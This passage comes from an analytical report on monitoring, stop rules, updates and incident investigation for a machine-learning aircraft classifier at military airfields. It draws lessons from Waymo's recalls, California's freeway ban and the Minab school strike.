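All these alarms depend on staff later finding out what each aircraft was. Suppose they can do this for only half of the friendly tracks. At the doubled rate they would then count an average of 6 errors instead of 12, and the alarm would not sound in 98 per cent of months. The unidentified half would probably also have a higher error rate than the identified half, because an aircraft missing from the flight records is likely to be late, diverted or damaged.

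The opposite error is harder to count because nobody reviews friendly labels. Checking a random sample would find very few missed drones among hundreds of genuine friendly flights. A better method is to compare every friendly label with the flight records after each shift and investigate any without a match.

The post can also watch for changed conditions, without knowing the aircraft's true identities, by comparing each week's traffic with the traffic in the test. Staff can compare the share of slow aircraft, flights outside the corridor and missing identification replies, among other features. In the test, 5 per cent of friendly tracks were helicopters, or about seven in an ordinary week. If slow aircraft suddenly make up a fifth of the traffic, the test result no longer applies, and the post can act that day instead of waiting for mistakes. The comparison can reveal changes only in features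 that someone thought to measure.

### Rules for stopping and restarting

Anyone in a US Air Force unit may already call "knock-it-off" when something looks wrong. A stop rule specifies additional events that stop the system even if nobody is alarmed. Staff should write the rule before the system goes into use, because after several quiet months someone can always argue for waiting another week.

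| Event | What the post does | What has to happen before it restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 9 wrong hostile labels in a month | Headquarters confirms each engagement | A month with fewer than 9 |
| 12 wrong hostile labels in a month | Switches the display off and works without the classifier | Staff find a cause, test the correction, and the commander signs again |
| The software version is not the one on the record | Switches the display off | Staff restore the old version, or the commander accepts the new one |
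| The launcher refuses an approved launch inside the corridor | Saves the log and tells headquarters within the hour | Staff establish whether the aircraft was friendly and, if so, why the operator approved |
| The post fires at a friendly aircraft | Switches the display off, and headquarters warns the other nine airfields | Investigators replay the track and headquarters decides whether the fault is shared |

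If operators stop using the classifier, the planners expect 2 missed hostile drones a month instead of 0.4. Operators who doubt they can work without it will find reasons to keep using it.

### Updates

An update can invalidate earlier test results because the tests measured the errors of a different program. With rule-based software, an engineer can often trace which functions a change affects and retest those. Retraining a learned system can have side effects anywhere in its behavior, so the developer's description of the change is not enough to tell which earlier results still hold.

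Monitoring found a fault in how Waymo's cars responded to stopped school buses fairly quickly, but validating the correction did not settle whether it had worked. According to the company's NHTSA filing, the software release that caused the problem was in wide use from mid-September 2025, and field monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, without any police citation. Engineers identified the behaviour in October while analysing a rise in the number of cars passing stopped buses. Waymo validated its correction before releasing it, but NHTSA has an inquiry into the remedy that covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times.

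The airfield can recover some of its old evidence by replaying recordings. If the ten airfields have a month of tracks with known identities, staff can run 6,000 friendly tracks through the new version in a day instead of waiting another month. If the new version makes no mistakes, the upper limit on its error rate is one in 2,000 for traffic like that month's.

Headquarters has to keep these recordings from the developer, or the new version may have already learned the correct classifications from them. Replay is also a weak test for aircraft that are rare in the recordings. If the update changes how the radar builds its tracks, the old recordings no longer resemble what the classifier will receive.

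The operators' results are harder to reuse, because an exercise showing that they catch most of the old version's mistakes does not apply if the new version makes different ones. The post should repeat at least part of the exercise with tracks the new version gets wrong.

After the replay, headquarters can run both versions on live traffic while displaying only the old version's labels. In two weeks the ten airfields would see about 3,000 friendly tracks. If the versions disagreed on six, staff could investigate those six closely. This comparison takes little work and shows what the update changed, but it cannot reveal mistakes that both versions make. One airfield should then use the new version for a few weeks before the others do. If all ten switch at once, a new fault will reach all of them, and headquarters will have no airfield still using the old version for comparison.

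### Systems that keep learning

Some learned systems keep adjusting their parameters in use. The airfield's classifier does not, and its commander should be reluctant to accept one that does. Each adjustment would leave the post with a slightly different system from the one it tested, so no run of clean tracks would come from a single version. The ten copies would also diverge as each learned from its own traffic, which would make their pooled record much less informative.

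If such a system learned from the operators' answers, at high dependence 55 per cent of its wrong hostile labels would come back to it as confirmed examples. This would reinforce its mistakes, and operators and classifier might agree more and more often in the log. An enemy could also send harmless drones until the system learned to ignore them.

Learning in the field is useful when an enemy changes tactics every week, because a fixed classifier becomes outdated. A reasonable compromise is to collect new data continuously but retrain away from the post, then release the result as an ordinary update that staff can replay and compare. If the system has to learn in place, it should save a copy of its parameters at each change and test itself every night on a fixed set of recorded tracks. If it mislabels any, it should return to the last copy that labelled them all correctly.

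### California's freeway ban

Waymo restricted its cars' freeway driving twice in the spring of 2026, after they entered construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. According to the company's July filing with NHTSA, the first restriction was to last until Waymo had improved how the cars learned about planned closures. The second began in May. Waymo started to resume freeway service on 25 June with new software that recognises construction zones better and slows the car when it may be in one. Remote staff could also do more to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

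Eleven more closed-lane incidents occurred between 1 October and 9 November. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, and noted that the latest incidents came after the corrections made in the spring. The DMV cited three cars that entered a closure on Route 101 and another that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then suspended its freeway service in every market.

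The fleet's average safety record was good throughout. Waymo says its cars are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that the cars' crash rate per million miles was falling.

These figures do not contradict the DMV, because they are averages over all the miles the cars drive. Closed lanes make up a tiny part of those miles, so even a high rate of entering them would hardly affect the average. The rate that matters to a road worker is how often the cars enter a closed lane when they encounter one.

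None of the closed-lane incidents in the autumn caused a collision or an injury, but the DMV acted on them because it treated repeated near misses as evidence of a problem. This is the right approach when every copy of the software may share the same fault. The DMV could take it because the incidents happened on public roads, in front of police and passengers. When an operator at a military post rejects a wrong label, there are no outside witnesses, so the post has to record the error.

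The ban could lead to more injuries if passengers switch to human drivers on the same freeways. But the DMV limited it to the roads where the problem occurred and left the cars running on city streets, so most of the fleet's benefit remained.

The condition for lifting it is less precise. Waymo has to show that its corrective action is effective, but it had already resumed freeway service in June after corrections that proved inadequate. A numerical threshold would help. For example, showing that the cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the closed lanes they encounter would take about 3,000 encounters without an entry, by the rule of three. Waymo is continuing freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, which is a safer way to collect these encounters.

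### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so the account below relies on officials who described the findings to Bloomberg, as relayed by the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. According to this account, the strike killed 123 children.

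The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Walls, separate entrances and a playground had been visible in satellite images for years, but the main intelligence database used for targeting still listed the site as military. An analyst reportedly noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to that database.

The officials said that heavy dependence on AI contributed to the strike, along with faulty intelligence and dated imagery. By their account, some Central Command staff relied too much on the Maven Smart System and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials also mentioned cuts in civilian protection staff and the order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Palantir, which makes Maven, has said that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying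 deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

The reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the school. A UN-backed fact-finding mission, which put the deaths at more than 150, found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. This finding does not cover what the software did.

If the officials' account is right, the staff made an error of omission by taking the lack of a warning to mean that the intelligence was current. Testing how accurately Maven processes its data would not have exposed the problem, because the data itself was wrong. The airfield has a similar weakness in the flight schedule that the operator uses to check a label. The log should therefore record when each schedule was issued as well as what it contained.

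The analyst's 2019 note was in effect a hazard report, made more than six years before the strike. It failed because it never reached anyone who could correct the target record. Encouraging more reporting would not have solved that. Each report needs an owner with the authority to change the data or the software, and a deadline for answering the person who made it.

The dispute over Maven also shows how a check can end up with nobody responsible for it. Staff expected the software to find outdated intelligence, but Palantir did not regard this as its job. A planner who had listed "confirm that the intelligence is current" among the sub-decisions would have had to name someone to do it. A source told Bloomberg that Palantir has since built tools to flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. These tools may well help, but they could also strengthen the belief that the software is checking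 the intelligence.

Other units have had little official chance to learn from this. The military opened its investigation in March and interviewed service members, and CNN later reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. A useful account can leave out the details that have to stay secret. Britain, for example, published a summary of its Tornado inquiry that included the faulty rule, the missing codes and the gaps in training.

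### Finding causes and assigning blame

The day after Minab was hit, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait*, an AP report in the Times of Israel, describes no role for AI, but it illustrates a problem that any investigation of a shared decision will face. An official said the Army's investigators set out to establish facts, and that establishing wrongdoing would have required a different kind of inquiry. The investigators recommended no discipline. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded in the attack, has complained to Congress and wants someone outside the Army to investigate.

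The two kinds of inquiry are better kept separate because an operator who expects punishment will say less about a skipped check, and what the operator saw and believed is often the only evidence missing from the log. But people who have lost friends or relatives may see an inquiry without blame as a way to protect senior officers, especially when the organisation investigates itself. An independent body can reduce that suspicion. In its investigation of how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses in Austin, the NTSB has made both the company and the school district parties, and it intends to issue recommendations to prevent similar incidents.

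At the airfield, investigators should first save the exact version of the classifier, the log and the radar recording, because an automatic update could overwrite the software within hours. They should interview the operator before the operator sees a replay, which could change what they remember. Investigators can then replay the track, changing one detail at a time. If restoring the identification reply changes the label to friendly, for example, they should examine how the classifier treats missing replies. Headquarters should then also search all ten airfields' logs for similar cases.

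Near misses will provide most of the evidence. At the 1 per cent limit and high dependence, operators would wrongly approve 3.3 engagements a month. The corridor would block about 3.1 of these, and the other 0.17 would end in a launch. A post that investigated only launches might wait six months for its first case, but would probably have several in the first month if it investigated blocked approvals too.

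Each of those blocked approvals also records an operator's mistake, along with the operator's name and response time. If the commander uses these records to punish people, operators will soon learn to open every check and wait long enough to look careful before approving, and the log will no longer measure how carefully they work. The commander should promise in writing not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake that the launcher blocked, and should reserve discipline for people who conceal an error or deliberately bypass a control.
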